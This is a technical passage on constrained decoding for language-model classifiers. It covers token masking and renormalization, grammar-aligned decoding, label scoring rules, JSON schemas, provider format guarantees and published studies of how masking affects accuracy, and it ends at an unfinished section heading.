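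Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write the masking and renormalization as one formula. With $A_i$ for the set of tokens allowed at step $i$, and $t_{<i}$ for the tokens already written, the new probability of token $t_i$ is

$$q(t_i \mid x, t_{<i}) = \frac{p(t_i \mid x, t_{<i}) \, \mathbf{1}[t_i \in A_i]}{Z_i}, \qquad Z_i = \sum_{t \in A_i} p(t \mid x, t_{<i})$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[t_i \in A_i]$ is 1 for an allowed token and 0 for a blocked one. $Z_i$ is the total probability of the allowed tokens before renormalization.

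With greedy decoding, the third step makes no difference, because dividing every probability by the same number doesn't change which is highest. For a given prompt, the mask changes a greedy answer only if that answer would otherwise have contained something other than a bare label. If the model would have written a bare label anyway, each token of that label was already the most probable in the whole vocabulary, so it is still the most probable among the allowed tokens.

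### Two ways to renormalize

Greedy decoding can miss the most probable label when several labels share a first token. Masking can also cause this, as in the following invented example. For one review, the model assigns first-token probabilities of 0.55 to "The", 0.25 to "very" and 0.20 to "neutral". After "very", it assigns 0.4 to "positive", 0.1 to "negative" and 0.5 to "good". After a complete label, it always stops.

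Greedy decoding with a mask skips "The", picks "very" and then picks "positive". The joint probability of "very positive" is 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10, while "neutral" has a probability of 0.20. Masking led to the less probable label because half the probability of "very" came from "very good", which is not in the label set. The program did not have this information when it picked the first token.

The same problem affects the label probabilities. Renormalizing at each step gives "very" 0.25/0.45 = 0.556 and "neutral" 0.20/0.45 = 0.444. After "very", it gives "positive" 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, so "very positive" gets 0.556 × 0.8 = 0.444, the same as "neutral". The alternative is to compute each label's joint probability first, then divide each by their total, 0.325.

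| Label | Joint probability | Renormalized at each step | Renormalized over whole labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| very positive | 0.100 | 0.444 | 0.308 |
| very negative | 0.025 | 0.111 | 0.077 |
| neutral | 0.200 | 0.444 | 0.615 |

For a label $y$ in the label set $\mathcal{Y}$, the two results are

$$P_{\text{step}}(y \mid x) = \frac{P(y \mid x)}{\prod_i Z_i}, \qquad P_{\text{whole}}(y \mid x) = \frac{P(y \mid x)}{\sum_{y' \in \mathcal{Y}} P(y' \mid x)}$$

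The first formula divides by a different number for each path, 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.225 for "very positive" and 0.45 for "neutral". Nguyen and colleagues point out that no $Z_i$ exceeds 1, so masking never makes an allowed answer less probable. But it raises the probability of some labels more than others. The second formula divides every label's probability by the same number, so "neutral" remains twice as probable as "very positive".

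The second distribution is more faithful to the model's probabilities for the label strings, but it won't always give a better classification. Step-by-step renormalization transfers the probability of "very good" to the two labels that begin with "very", one of which, "very positive", means almost the same thing. Whole-label renormalization transfers most of it to "neutral". If the blocked phrase had been "very long", there would be no reason to favour "very positive". The choice seems to matter little on average, since greedy masking and whole-label comparison had the same mean accuracy in Cook and Song's tests.

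With both methods, the output doesn't show that 67.5% of the probability lay outside the label set. A program can record this figure before renormalizing. If the figure is high for many texts, the prompt is probably not conveying the format, even though every output is a valid label.

### Grammar-aligned decoding

In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave that name to the goal of sampling allowed strings in proportion to their original probabilities under the model. They studied grammars, which are sets of rules that define the allowed strings. A grammar can allow three labels or every valid program in a programming language.

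The simplest way to reach this goal is rejection sampling, in which the model writes freely and a program discards any invalid output and runs the model again. Retrying after an unreadable answer is also rejection sampling if the model samples its tokens. In the film example, this would take about three attempts per text on average, because only 32.5% of outputs are labels. Rejection sampling becomes impractical when valid outputs are very rare.

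To sample from the same distribution one token at a time, a program has to multiply each token's probability by $c$, the probability that an unrestricted continuation will end in an allowed string. Park and colleagues call this the expected future grammaticality:

$$Q(t_i \mid x, t_{<i}) \propto p(t_i \mid x, t_{<i}) \cdot c(t_1, \ldots, t_i)$$

In the example, $c$ is 0.5 for "very" and 1 for "neutral". The products are 0.125 and 0.20, which become 0.385 and 0.615 after renormalization. "Positive" has a probability of 0.8 after "very", so "very positive" gets 0.308, as in the last column of the table. Ordinary masking in effect sets $c$ to 1 for every token that could still lead to an allowed string, however unlikely that is.

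Park and colleagues showed how large this distortion can be by asking Mixtral-8x7B for a string of zeros and ones that ended in 1. About 90% of its answers did. When they added a grammar that allowed only "00000" and the 16 five-digit strings that begin with 1, the share fell to 30%. The model generated 0 as the first digit about half the time, and the mask then allowed only "00000". *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) calculates the effect for a model that assigns equal probability to all 17 strings. Masking raises the probability of "00000" from 1/17 to 1/2. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) extends the analysis to speculative decoding, which speeds up generation by drafting several tokens and then checking them with the main model.

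With a short list of labels, a program can compute $c$ exactly by running the model along every path in the trie. Larger grammars allow too many strings for this, so Park and colleagues developed an approximation called ASAp. It starts with ordinary masking. After each sample, it lowers its estimates of $c$ using the probability that was blocked along the sampled path. In the film example, one sample of "very positive" would lower the estimate for "very" from 1 to its true value of 0.5.

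Convergence can be much slower with realistic grammars. Park and colleagues used Mistral-7B to draw 2,000 samples per problem with each method on 36 programming and parsing problems. On one problem, ASAp produced 1,588 correct programs and ordinary masking produced 12, but on another, ASAp produced 69 and masking produced 363. ASAp also needs many samples for the same prompt, whereas a classifier usually answers each prompt once.

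*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) lists later approximations based on Markov chain Monte Carlo and sequential Monte Carlo, two families of sampling methods. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead describes training the model to work under a grammar so that a single greedy pass gives better results. These methods are unnecessary when the label set is small enough to score every label.

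### Scoring every label

Rank classification, the method T0's developers used, avoids generation by scoring every label string. The trie reduces the work, because labels that share a beginning also share the computation for it. Cook and Song compared three basic scoring rules. With $\ell_i$ for the logarithm of the probability of token $i$, and $n$ for the number of tokens in the label, the scores are

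$$s_{\text{total}}(y) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i, \qquad s_{\text{length}}(y) = \frac{s_{\text{total}}(y)}{n}, \qquad s_{\text{Google}}(y) = \frac{s_{\text{total}}(y)}{\left(\frac{5+n}{6}\right)^{0.6}}$$

The first is the total log-probability. The second, length normalization, takes the average per token, so that long labels don't lose merely by having more tokens. The third is a milder correction that Google developed for machine translation. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. Applied to the film example, without counting the end token, the rules give these results:

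| Label | Total log-probability | Length normalization | Google's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| very positive | 0.308 | 0.469 | 0.343 |
| very negative | 0.077 | 0.235 | 0.097 |
| neutral | 0.615 | 0.297 | 0.560 |

Scoring labels by total log-probability gives the same result as whole-label renormalization. Length normalization selects "very positive" instead, so it can overcorrect. Long labels are especially likely to benefit if their first tokens make the last ones almost certain. In the fact-checking label "NOT ENOUGH INFO", for example, "INFO" is very probable after "NOT ENOUGH", so it raises the label's average log-probability but provides almost no evidence about whether the label fits the text.

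Cook and Song's decision-only scoring leaves such tokens out. It counts only the set of positions $D(y)$ where the trie offers more than one way to continue:

$$s^{D}_{\text{total}}(y) = \sum_{i \in D(y)} \ell_i$$

The two normalized versions use the number of decision positions in place of $n$. The score for "very positive" doesn't change, because both of its tokens are decisions. The fact-checking labels "SUPPORTS", "REFUTES" and "NOT ENOUGH INFO" differ at the first token, so the program can ignore "ENOUGH INFO". But if the model was about to write "NOT SUPPORTED", decision-only scoring would wrongly count the probability of "NOT" towards "NOT ENOUGH INFO".

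The savings are greatest for long lists of labels. With the Gemma 4 tokenizer, decision-only scoring cut the number of decoding steps by 96% on a dataset with 77 types of banking query, by 92% on one with 151 types of request, and by 88% on one with newsgroup topics. (The time saved is not exactly proportional, because each run has other costs.)

All of Cook and Song's scoring rules gave the same mean accuracy for plain-text labels. For JSON answers, length normalization lowered accuracy from 0.713 with total log-probability to 0.681. The decision-only version of length normalization reached 0.715, which suggests that the predictable tokens caused the loss.

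Scoring also gives a measure of confidence, so doubtful texts can go to a human reader. Cook and Song measured how often a correct answer had higher confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. The rate was 0.764 for total log-probability, 0.569 for agreement among ten samples, and between 0.59 and 0.66 for the model's stated confidence, depending on the format.

Single-letter labels take the least compute to score, but replacing the label names with them lowered mean accuracy from 0.723 to 0.667 under constrained decoding. Accuracy fell almost as much without the constraint, from 0.724 to 0.671, so the loss came from the letters rather than the constraint.

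### Regular expressions and JSON schemas

A trie can hold only a finite list of answers. A regular expression can also describe answers with a free part. This one requires a line of reasoning before the label:

```
Reason: [^\n]+\nLabel: (very positive|neutral|very negative)
```

The part in square brackets allows any characters except a line break. To apply the expression, a program converts it into a finite automaton, a set of states connected by arrows that stand for characters. In each state, the program allows only tokens whose characters follow the arrows leading from it.

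For JSON answers, the designer writes a schema, a description of the permitted fields and values. The keyword "enum" gives the enumerated values that a field may take:

```
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "label": {
      "type": "string",
      "enum": ["very positive", "neutral", "very negative"]
    }
  },
  "required": ["label"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The program compiles the schema into a grammar and masks tokens as before. The grammar fixes the brackets, quotation marks and field name, so the model chooses only among the three labels.

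Nguyen and colleagues distinguish format constraints, which fix the structure of an answer, from validity constraints, which exclude invalid answers within that structure. For a classifier, the list of allowed labels is the validity constraint. Without it, the model could still write {"label": "very good"}.

### Lists without repeats

In a multi-label task, a grammar can guarantee the brackets and separators and also prevent the same label from appearing twice. The simplest method is to fix the order of the labels. In the following grammar for three film topics, text in quotation marks is literal and a vertical bar separates alternatives:

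```
list        ::= "[]" | "[" from-acting "]"
from-acting ::= "acting" after-acting | from-comedy
after-acting ::= "" | ", " from-comedy
from-comedy ::= "comedy" after-comedy | "music"
after-comedy ::= "" | ", music"
```

The grammar allows all eight possible label sets, including the empty one, each with its labels in one fixed order. It needs about two rules per label, so it stays small even for long lists. However, a model that starts with "music" can no longer add "acting", so preventing repeated labels can cause omissions. Listing the labels in the same order in the prompt, and asking the model to follow it, should reduce this risk.

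If the labels can appear in any order, an automaton needs a separate state for each set of labels already written, which means 16,384 states for the 14 patent categories. A program that controls generation directly can avoid this by removing each label from the trie once the model has written it.

Users of hosted models have less choice. The documentation of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Cloud lists no supported rule against repeated items in a list, so a parser should still remove duplicates. A schema can instead have one required true-or-false field for each label. This prevents repeated and skipped labels, though the values can still be wrong.

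### Engines

The software that computes the masks is often called an engine. Cook and Song name Outlines, Guidance and XGrammar as frameworks that make a model's output fit a regular expression or grammar. Some programs for running models have similar features built in. Lee and colleagues mention vLLM, which serves models to many users. The program llama.cpp, popular for running models on local computers, accepts grammars much like the one above.

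An engine's main difficulty is that a model's tokens don't line up with the parts of a grammar. In JSON, for example, one rule may produce the closing quotation mark and another the closing bracket, but a tokenizer may have a single token for both. An engine that checked only for the quotation mark would block this token even though its text is valid. The engine therefore has to work out quickly which of many thousands of tokens fit each point in the grammar. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Park, Zhou and D'Antoni, 2025) presents a method that does the preparatory part of this computation 17.71 times faster than existing approaches.

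### What the large providers guarantee

OpenAI introduced schema-constrained output with a version of GPT-4o in August 2024. *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* reports that the new model followed complex schemas in 100% of OpenAI's tests, while an older version of GPT-4 scored below 40%. OpenAI had also trained the new model to understand such schemas, so masking alone does not explain the improvement.

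By 2026, the other large providers offered the feature too. The table compares OpenAI's *Structured outputs* guide with Anthropic's *Structured outputs* and Google Cloud's *Structured output*.

| Provider | Guarantee | Exceptions and limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The answer follows the schema and contains no value outside an enumerated list | Refusals, answers cut off at the token limit, at most 1,000 enumerated values per schema |
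| Anthropic | The answer follows the schema in most cases | Refusals, answers cut off at the token limit, changes in capitalization |
| Google Cloud | The answer always follows the schema | Long lists of values can make a request fail, and fields are optional by default |

Several of these exceptions affect classifiers directly. Anthropic warns that a label defined as "Conversation topic 3" may come back as "Conversation Topic 3" with no error message, and recommends ignoring case when comparing labels. On Google Cloud, the returned object may have no label if the designer doesn't mark the label field as required.

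Providers treat unsupported schema features differently. OpenAI and Anthropic return an error, as does Amazon Bedrock, according to AWS's *Structured output* page. Google Cloud ignores the unsupported field and processes the request, so a rule the designer relied on may have no effect.

A plain JSON setting guarantees less than a schema. OpenAI's "JSON mode" ensures valid JSON but not any particular fields or values. Without a schema, Google Cloud's JSON setting is only a strong hint to the model, with a small risk of malformed output. For single-label classification, Google Cloud also offers an output type that returns one enumerated value with no JSON around it. Google's *Structured outputs* guide for its Gemini models lists classification as a use of schemas, with an example that has four types of spam, including "other".

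A schema forces the model to choose a category even if none fits, so a category such as "other" is useful. OpenAI warns that a model may make up values when the input is unrelated to the schema, and suggests telling it what to return in that case.

With Anthropic's models, the grammar applies to the final answer but not to the reasoning that comes before it. Anthropic also automatically adds a description of the format to the prompt, so a test that compares its models with and without a schema changes the prompt as well as the token mask.

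### Token boundaries and leading spaces

Many tokenizers have one token for a word with a space before it and another for the same word without the space. In the Llama 3.1 tokenizer, for example, "culture" is token 70905 without the space and token 7829 with it. If a prompt ends in "Label:", the natural continuation is usually a space followed by the word. A trie that contains only "neutral" without the space would block the version with the space and force the model to use a less probable token. Adding both versions to the trie and removing the space from the output avoids this problem.

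Hamilton and Mimno (2025), in *Lost in Space*, tested how much such details matter. They used eight instruction-tuned models, a smaller and a larger one from each of the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Phi 3 families. The models judged 1,000 items from each of four datasets. Two had human ratings of how similar two words or two sentences were. The other two had yes-or-no labels for whether two questions were duplicates and whether a message was toxic.

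Hamilton and Mimno used a grammar in llama.cpp to restrict each answer to one of five formats: integers, real numbers from 0 to 1, percentages, two values such as "True" and "False", or a five-point scale of agreement. They also varied whether the answer was in digits or words, whether it began with a new line, and whether its first token included a space. The experiment produced 1.28 million classifications.

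Hamilton and Mimno report that tokens with a leading space improved performance by 5% to 10%. Starting the answer with a new line also helped, and the leading space added little when the new line was present. The effect appeared in the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families but not in Phi.

Training data may explain the difference. In a large sample of online text, the Llama, Gemma and Qwen tokenizers produced tokens with a leading space 2.5 to 2.7 times as often as the same tokens without one. For Phi, the ratio was only 1.66. The models had probably seen the versions with a space more often, so they learned to use them better. Llama's internal representations of the two versions were also far from identical, with a similarity of 0.37 to 0.39 on a scale where 1 means the same direction. Hamilton and Mimno note that this evidence doesn't prove the cause.

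The output format made a larger difference. The table shows the mean rank correlation with the human labels, which is 1 if the two rankings agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Output format | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Real numbers from 0 to 1 | 0.507 | 0.497 |
| Five-point scale | 0.312 | 0.325 |
| Percentages | 0.296 | 0.306 |
| Two values | 0.266 | 0.302 |
| Integers | 0.197 | 0.274 |

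Hamilton and Mimno write that real numbers worked best for every model, but their results show two exceptions. The larger Qwen model did better with percentages (0.659 against 0.609), and the larger Phi model did about equally well with the five-point scale. The measure may also favour real numbers, because a model that can give only two answers can't rank texts finely. That can't fully explain the advantage of real numbers, since percentages also allow fine distinctions and scored much lower.

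Hamilton and Mimno found an advantage for real numbers, whereas Atreja and colleagues found that asking for scores usually lowered compliance, but the two studies differed in what they asked for and what they measured. Atreja and colleagues asked for a score for every label, with a total of 1, and measured whether unconstrained answers were readable. Hamilton and Mimno asked for a single number and measured the quality of answers that a grammar had already made readable. Numerical answers therefore look more promising with a constraint than without one, at least for categories that lie on a scale, such as toxicity. The designer still has to choose a threshold that turns the number into a label.

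## Whether constrained decoding changes accuracy

Constrained decoding ensures that every answer can be parsed, but researchers disagree about whether it also makes answers less accurate. Part of the disagreement comes from studies that combine several measures, such as asking for JSON in the prompt, switching on a provider's JSON setting and masking tokens. These studies can't show which measure changed the accuracy.

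### The dispute over format restrictions

In *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), Tam, Wu and colleagues compared answers in ordinary sentences with answers in JSON and two similar data formats. In some tests, they requested the format only in the prompt. In others, they switched on JSON mode, which they treated as a kind of constrained decoding.

Models did badly on reasoning tasks in JSON mode. When asked to join the last letters of four names, GPT-3.5 Turbo had an accuracy of 56.7% answering in ordinary sentences and 1.8% in JSON mode. Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy fell from 65.4% to 0.7%. In JSON mode, GPT-3.5 Turbo always put the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so it answered before working through the names.

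Classification gave a different picture. The table shows accuracy with ordinary sentences, then with JSON mode.

| Task | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 44.1% → 51.9% | 41.6% → 84.9% | 12.0% → 22.6% |
| Topics of financial texts | 63.0% → 66.0% | 63.5% → 66.8% | 60.3% → 54.8% |
| Plausibility of sports statements | 67.2% → 76.8% | 79.9% → 77.8% | 69.5% → 72.1% |
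| Stereotypes | 72.7% → 78.1% | 68.6% → 67.2% | 65.3% → 74.6% |

Accuracy was higher with JSON mode in nine of the 12 comparisons. The largest gain was on the diagnosis task, which had 49 possible diseases. Tam and colleagues suggested that JSON mode helped by narrowing the possible answers. That may be only part of the reason, because just asking for JSON in the prompt had already raised Gemini's accuracy on this task to 60.3%.

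Format failures could also drastically lower a score. When Claude 3 Haiku was prompted for diagnoses in YAML, another data format, a program could not parse 86.7% of its answers, and its accuracy was 6.9%.

In Kurt's *Say What You Mean*, the company .txt, which develops the constrained decoding framework Outlines, disputed the conclusion about reasoning, arguing that the prompts were not equivalent. One JSON-mode prompt for the last-letter task included the instruction "You must use the tool" but did not describe a tool or mention JSON.

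Kurt then repeated the three reasoning tasks with Llama 3 8B and better prompts. Accuracy was slightly higher with constrained decoding on all three: 0.78 against 0.77 on school mathematics, 0.77 against 0.73 on the last-letter task, and 0.44 against 0.41 on a task about tracking swapped objects. These gains are small. The last-letter test had 150 questions, so a gain of 0.04 is about six answers. The company also has an interest in this result, but the objection to the original prompts is still valid.

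Kurt also showed how much the measured accuracy depended on the parser. On one set of recorded answers to the last-letter task, a strict pattern gave an accuracy of 0.35 and a more flexible set of patterns gave 0.61. The original study had used Claude 3 Haiku to extract the answers, which gave 0.57.

### Separating the request from the mask

Lee and colleagues ran the same prompts with and without a grammar, so any difference had to come from the grammar. They tested six open models on mathematics, science questions and logic puzzles in four formats, for a total of 72 combinations. Asking for a format lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points compared with free-form answers. Enforcing the format with a grammar lowered it by another 1.6 points.

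At least one of these effects was statistically significant in 39 of the combinations. The format request alone had a significant effect in 36 of them, and only three lost accuracy solely with the grammar.

The loss in accuracy seems to come from shortened reasoning. Most of the formatted answers were shorter than the free ones, and models most often switched from a right answer to a wrong one when the answer's length changed a lot. A classifier that writes only a label, such as "neutral", has no written reasoning to shorten, so it probably doesn't lose accuracy in this way.

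The scoring also gave no credit for the main benefit of a mask, which is valid formatting. When an answer's format was broken, the researchers searched the text for the answer, and they used a language model to judge the mathematics. The grammar raised the share of correctly formatted answers from 55.7% to 92.2%, but accuracy fell from 57.3% to 55.7%. A strict parser would have counted many of the broken answers as wrong, and the grammar would have looked much better.

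Recent closed models lost little or no accuracy. When the prompt asked for a format without enforcing it, average accuracy rose by 1.2 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and by 2.5 points each for Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano. The older GPT-5-nano lost 5.2 points.

GPT-5.4-nano also performed well with enforced JSON, but enforced XML cut its accuracy in mathematics by 59.4 points. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had used mainly JSON when training it on structured output. With XML, the model filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints," which the grammar accepted because it controlled only the structure around the answer. A list of permitted labels would have blocked these placeholders, but it would not have ensured that the model did the calculation.

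### A test of multiple-choice questions

Schall and de Melo (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, tested eleven open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and concluded that constraints affect classification less than other tasks. A JSON constraint lowered Phi-3's reading comprehension score from 72.8% to 63.2%. The classification tasks were two sets of multiple-choice questions, on which many models scored about the same with and without the constraint. For example, the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B scored 59.9% with it and 61.1% without it on MMLU's exam questions.

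The classification results varied more than the paper's description of them as "relatively stable" suggests. On MMLU, Phi-3 scored 55.4% with the constraint and 67.4% without it, and the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B scored 41.0% with it and 54.4% without it. Across both question sets, seven of the 22 differences between constrained and unconstrained scores were larger than five percentage points, and the constrained score was higher in two of those seven.

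The classification tests also didn't mask any tokens. The researchers simulated the constraint by placing the opening of a JSON object before the answer, then compared the probabilities of the possible answers. The differences therefore show how sensitive a model's choice can be to the text just before the label, but they provide little evidence about masking itself.

### What the proof covers

Nguyen and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, masking can't make a correct answer less likely. Let $x$ be the prompt, $R$ any reasoning the model has already written, and $y^*$ the correct answer. With $Z_i$ again standing for the total probability of the allowed tokens at step $i$, the probability of a correct answer with $n$ tokens under the mask is

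$$P_{\text{mask}}(y^* \mid x, R) = \frac{P(y^* \mid x, R)}{\prod_{i=1}^{n} Z_i} \geq P(y^* \mid x, R)$$

The inequality holds because no $Z_i$ exceeds 1. The probability rises if, at any step in writing the correct answer, the mask blocks a token that the model might otherwise have written. In the earlier film example, masking raised the probability of "very positive" from 0.10 to 0.444.

The proof depends on four conditions:

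- The prompt and any reasoning before the answer are the same with and without the mask.
- The constraint permits the correct answer.
- Only one exact string counts as correct.
- The model samples its answer, so that expected accuracy equals the probability of the correct answer.

The third condition rules out lenient parsers. Suppose that in the film example the model would also write "The review is very positive." with a probability of 0.50. A lenient parser accepts both this sentence and the bare label, so it finds the right label with a probability of 0.60 without the mask. With the mask, the probability falls to 0.444, because the mask blocks the sentence, although it makes the bare label more likely.

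Nguyen and colleagues describe a similar case with JSON. If an evaluation accepts JSON inside a code fence but the schema forbids the fence, the mask can block answers that would have counted as correct. They advise using a schema that allows every form the evaluation accepts.

The experiments mainly tested reasoning, using mathematics and last-letter tasks, but the results illustrate why restricting a classifier to a list of labels matters more than enforcing punctuation. In one last-letter test, Llama 3 8B reasoned freely and then gave its answer in JSON. Enforcing the JSON structure left its accuracy at 53.6%. Also requiring the answer to have exactly four letters raised accuracy to 71.0%, because many answers had contained spaces or the wrong number of letters.

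They also ran one small classification test. Four Qwen models labelled film reviews as "Positive" or "Negative", and the prompt asked for exactly one of those words. The table shows each model's accuracy without a mask and how many percentage points it changed under two masks. One mask allowed only "Positive" and "Negative", and the other allowed only substitutes, such as "Good" and "Bad".

| Model | Accuracy without a mask | Change with requested labels only | Change with other words only |
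|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 81.6% | 0.0 | −5.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 92.6% | 0.0 | −9.2 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 89.6% | 0.0 | −8.8 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 94.6% | +0.2 | −8.8 |

Accuracy barely changed when the mask allowed only the labels requested in the prompt. It fell by 5.6 to 9.2 points when the mask allowed only words the prompt had not requested, even though the program counted each substitute as the sentiment it stood for. A designer who changes the label strings in the mask therefore needs to change them in the prompt too.

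Schall and de Melo found a similar mismatch on reading comprehension. When the mask required JSON but the prompt asked for an ordinary answer, the base version of Mistral 7B fell from 71.5% to 4.6%, while the instruction-tuned version fell only from 73.7% to 70.9%.

### The case of greedy decoding

Most classifiers use greedy decoding, which the proof doesn't cover. A separate argument, inferred from how masking works, does cover it, but none of these studies tests that argument directly.

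Under greedy decoding, a mask doesn't change the answer if the model would have written a bare label anyway. Otherwise, its effect on the score depends on how the parser would have treated the unmasked answer. The table shows three possible outputs for a film review whose gold label is "very positive".

| Output without a mask | Strict parser | Lenient parser | Possible effect of masking |
|---|---|---|---|
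| very positive | Correct | Correct | None |
| The reviewer loved this film. | Unreadable | Unreadable | Can only help |
| Answer: very positive | Unreadable | Correct | Can help under the strict parser, can hurt under the lenient one |

If the parser accepts only permitted token sequences and counts everything else as wrong, masking can't turn a correct greedy answer into a wrong one. Masking can lower accuracy, for example, if a lenient parser would have accepted an unconstrained answer such as "Answer: very positive". When the mask blocks "Answer", the model has to start with a label token to which it gave a lower probability, and that label may be wrong.

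The other source of changes in accuracy is a difference between the constrained and unconstrained setups. For example, the trie might lack the version of a label that starts with a space. Or the program might insert the opening of a JSON object that the model would have written differently, in which case the model chooses the label after different text.

### A direct comparison on classification

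Cook and Song provide the most direct evidence. They ran eleven open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on five datasets, using greedy decoding with and without a mask. The datasets had between 3 and 151 labels each and covered banking queries, requests to a virtual assistant, newsgroup topics, film reviews and fact-checking.

Excluding the two smallest models from the Llama 3.2 family, mean accuracy for plain-text labels was 0.724 without the mask and 0.723 with it. Nearly all of this difference comes from Gemma 4 E2B, whose accuracy fell from 0.645 to 0.639. Accuracy for the other eight models changed by no more than 0.001. Including the two Llama models lowers the means to about 0.659 without the mask and 0.656 with it.

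The weakest model's answers changed more than the averages suggest. On the banking queries, Llama 3.2 1B with masking gained the right label for 1.66% of texts that it otherwise got wrong or answered unreadably, and lost the right label for 11.59%. For Gemma 4 31B, neither figure was above 0.05% on any dataset.

The accuracy losses are consistent with the argument about greedy decoding. Cook and Song used a lenient parser for the unmasked answers, and some models added bullet points, "Answer:" or Markdown formatting, which the mask blocked. When the mask blocked a bullet point, a small model may have had no strong preference among the first tokens of the labels. This explanation is likely but unconfirmed, because the paper doesn't report how many of the lost answers had such additions.

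Masking reduced mean accuracy slightly more when the answer was in JSON, from 0.723 to 0.715, again excluding the two Llama models. The table compares the two formats for selected models and datasets. "Gained" is the share of texts that were right only with the mask, and "lost" is the share that were right only without it.

| Model and dataset | Plain text, gained | Plain text, lost | JSON, gained | JSON, lost |
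|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, banking | 1.66% | 11.59% | 4.22% | 20.13% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, fact-checking | 1.13% | 0.19% | 32.25% | 35.92% |
| Gemma 4 E2B, fact-checking | 0.00% | 0.10% | 1.01% | 7.62% |
| Qwen3 14B, film reviews | 0.00% | 0.00% | 7.47% | 8.91% |
| Gemma 4 31B, film reviews | 0.00% | 0.05% | 1.49% | 0.81% |

The mask alone is unlikely to explain the JSON results. On the film reviews, none of Qwen3 14B's plain-text answers changed between right and wrong from the unmasked to the masked runs, but more than 16% of its JSON answers did. In the masked JSON runs, the program wrote the beginning of the object in a form copied from three example outputs of each model, whereas in the unmasked runs the model wrote the whole object. Small differences in spacing, line breaks or token boundaries before the label could have changed which label the model chose.

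Someone who uses a JSON schema can check whether it changes accuracy by classifying a sample of labelled texts with and without the schema. Comparing total accuracy is not enough, because gains and losses can cancel out. With constrained decoding, Llama 3.2 1B's accuracy on fact-checking fell by less than four points, although about two thirds of its answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

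Cook and Song used only one prompt for each method and dataset, all in English, and did not let the models reason first, so their results may not hold for other prompts. Still, the results give little reason to expect masking to reduce accuracy for models with at least 4 billion parameters that write only a label.

### Letters instead of full names

Single-letter labels take the least compute to score, but they reduce accuracy far more than the mask does. In Cook and Song's tests, the mean loss was 3 to 6 points, depending on the format and whether they used a mask. The table shows plain-text accuracy with the mask for five of the models.

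| Model | Full names | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.490 | 0.341 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 0.639 | 0.545 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.706 | 0.616 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.731 | 0.702 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.801 | 0.795 |

Every answer in the table was a valid label, so the lower scores reflect wrong choices of category. With letters, the model has to identify the right category and also match it to its letter. Models can also be biased toward certain letters regardless of the text. The strongest model lost less than one point, so letters may be a reasonable choice for a large model that has to process many texts quickly, but full names are safer for a small model.

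### Confidence from label scores

Using letters instead of full label names only slightly worsened the confidence estimates taken from label probabilities. Cook and Song's separation score, the rate at which right answers had higher confidence than wrong ones, was 0.758 with letters and 0.764 with full names.

A classifier's confidence should also match its accuracy, so that about 80 of every 100 answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.223 when confidence was measured by total log-probability, and 0.150 when the models rated their own confidence on a five-step scale after giving the label.

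A five-step scale can't rank texts finely, and its separation score was only 0.636. Label probabilities are therefore better for choosing which answers a person should check. These probabilities need to be corrected before they can be read as error rates, for example by using a small set of labelled texts. Cook and Song suggest such a correction but did not test it.

One method also gives a useful confidence figure without masking the classification. The model writes its label freely, then judges in a second request whether that label is true or false. The probability of "True" had a separation score of 0.741, and accuracy stayed at 0.724 because the method doesn't change the label.

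### Failures that a mask hides

A mask makes the model output a label even when it would otherwise not have classified the text. Suppose a content filter has the labels "abusive" and "acceptable". For one message, the model gives a probability of 0.97 to openings of a refusal, such as "I can't", 0.02 to "acceptable" and 0.01 to "abusive". The mask rules out the refusal, so the program records "acceptable". Without the mask, the program would receive an answer it could not parse and could send the message to a person.

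The confidence score may not reveal the problem. If the program divides each label's probability by the sum of the two, "acceptable" gets 0.02/0.03, or 67%. This looks like moderate confidence, although the model gave the two labels a combined probability of only 3%.

Recording that total before renormalizing would flag the message. A low total may mean that the model was about to refuse, or only that it was starting a sentence with "The". Rerunning the flagged texts without the mask and saving the output would show which. Some refusals from hosted models remain visible even with the mask, since OpenAI and Anthropic list refusals as exceptions to their format guarantees.

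Texts that fit no category cause a similar problem. If someone submits a recipe to the film-review classifier, none of the permitted labels is correct, so the second condition of the proof fails. Even a better model could not answer correctly.

Two of Cook and Song's datasets have a label for texts that fit no ordinary category. The virtual-assistant dataset has "oos", short for out of scope, and the prompt told the model to use it for queries that matched none of the 150 listed intents. The fact-checking dataset has "NOT ENOUGH INFO" for claims that the evidence neither supports nor refutes. These labels differ in meaning. If the task were to classify reviews, for example, a recipe would be out of scope, whereas a review that says only "I saw it on Tuesday" would be in scope but wouldn't contain enough information to classify.

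Adding a label for out-of-scope inputs doesn't ensure that the model will use it. Cook and Song report accuracy over all the labels together, so their results don't show how well the models recognized out-of-scope queries. In Larson and Leach's study of scanned pages, more than half of Mistral 7B's rejections were invented labels, even though the prompt offered "none_of_the_above". A mask would have blocked the invented labels, but the model might then have assigned the page to one of the 16 ordinary types instead of writing "none_of_the_above". That would have turned a recognizable rejection into a false classification.

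A designer can test for this by including texts that belong to no category and counting how many receive an ordinary label. The designer can also count how many texts that do belong to a category receive the "none" label, since a model can overuse it.

### Reasoning before the constrained answer

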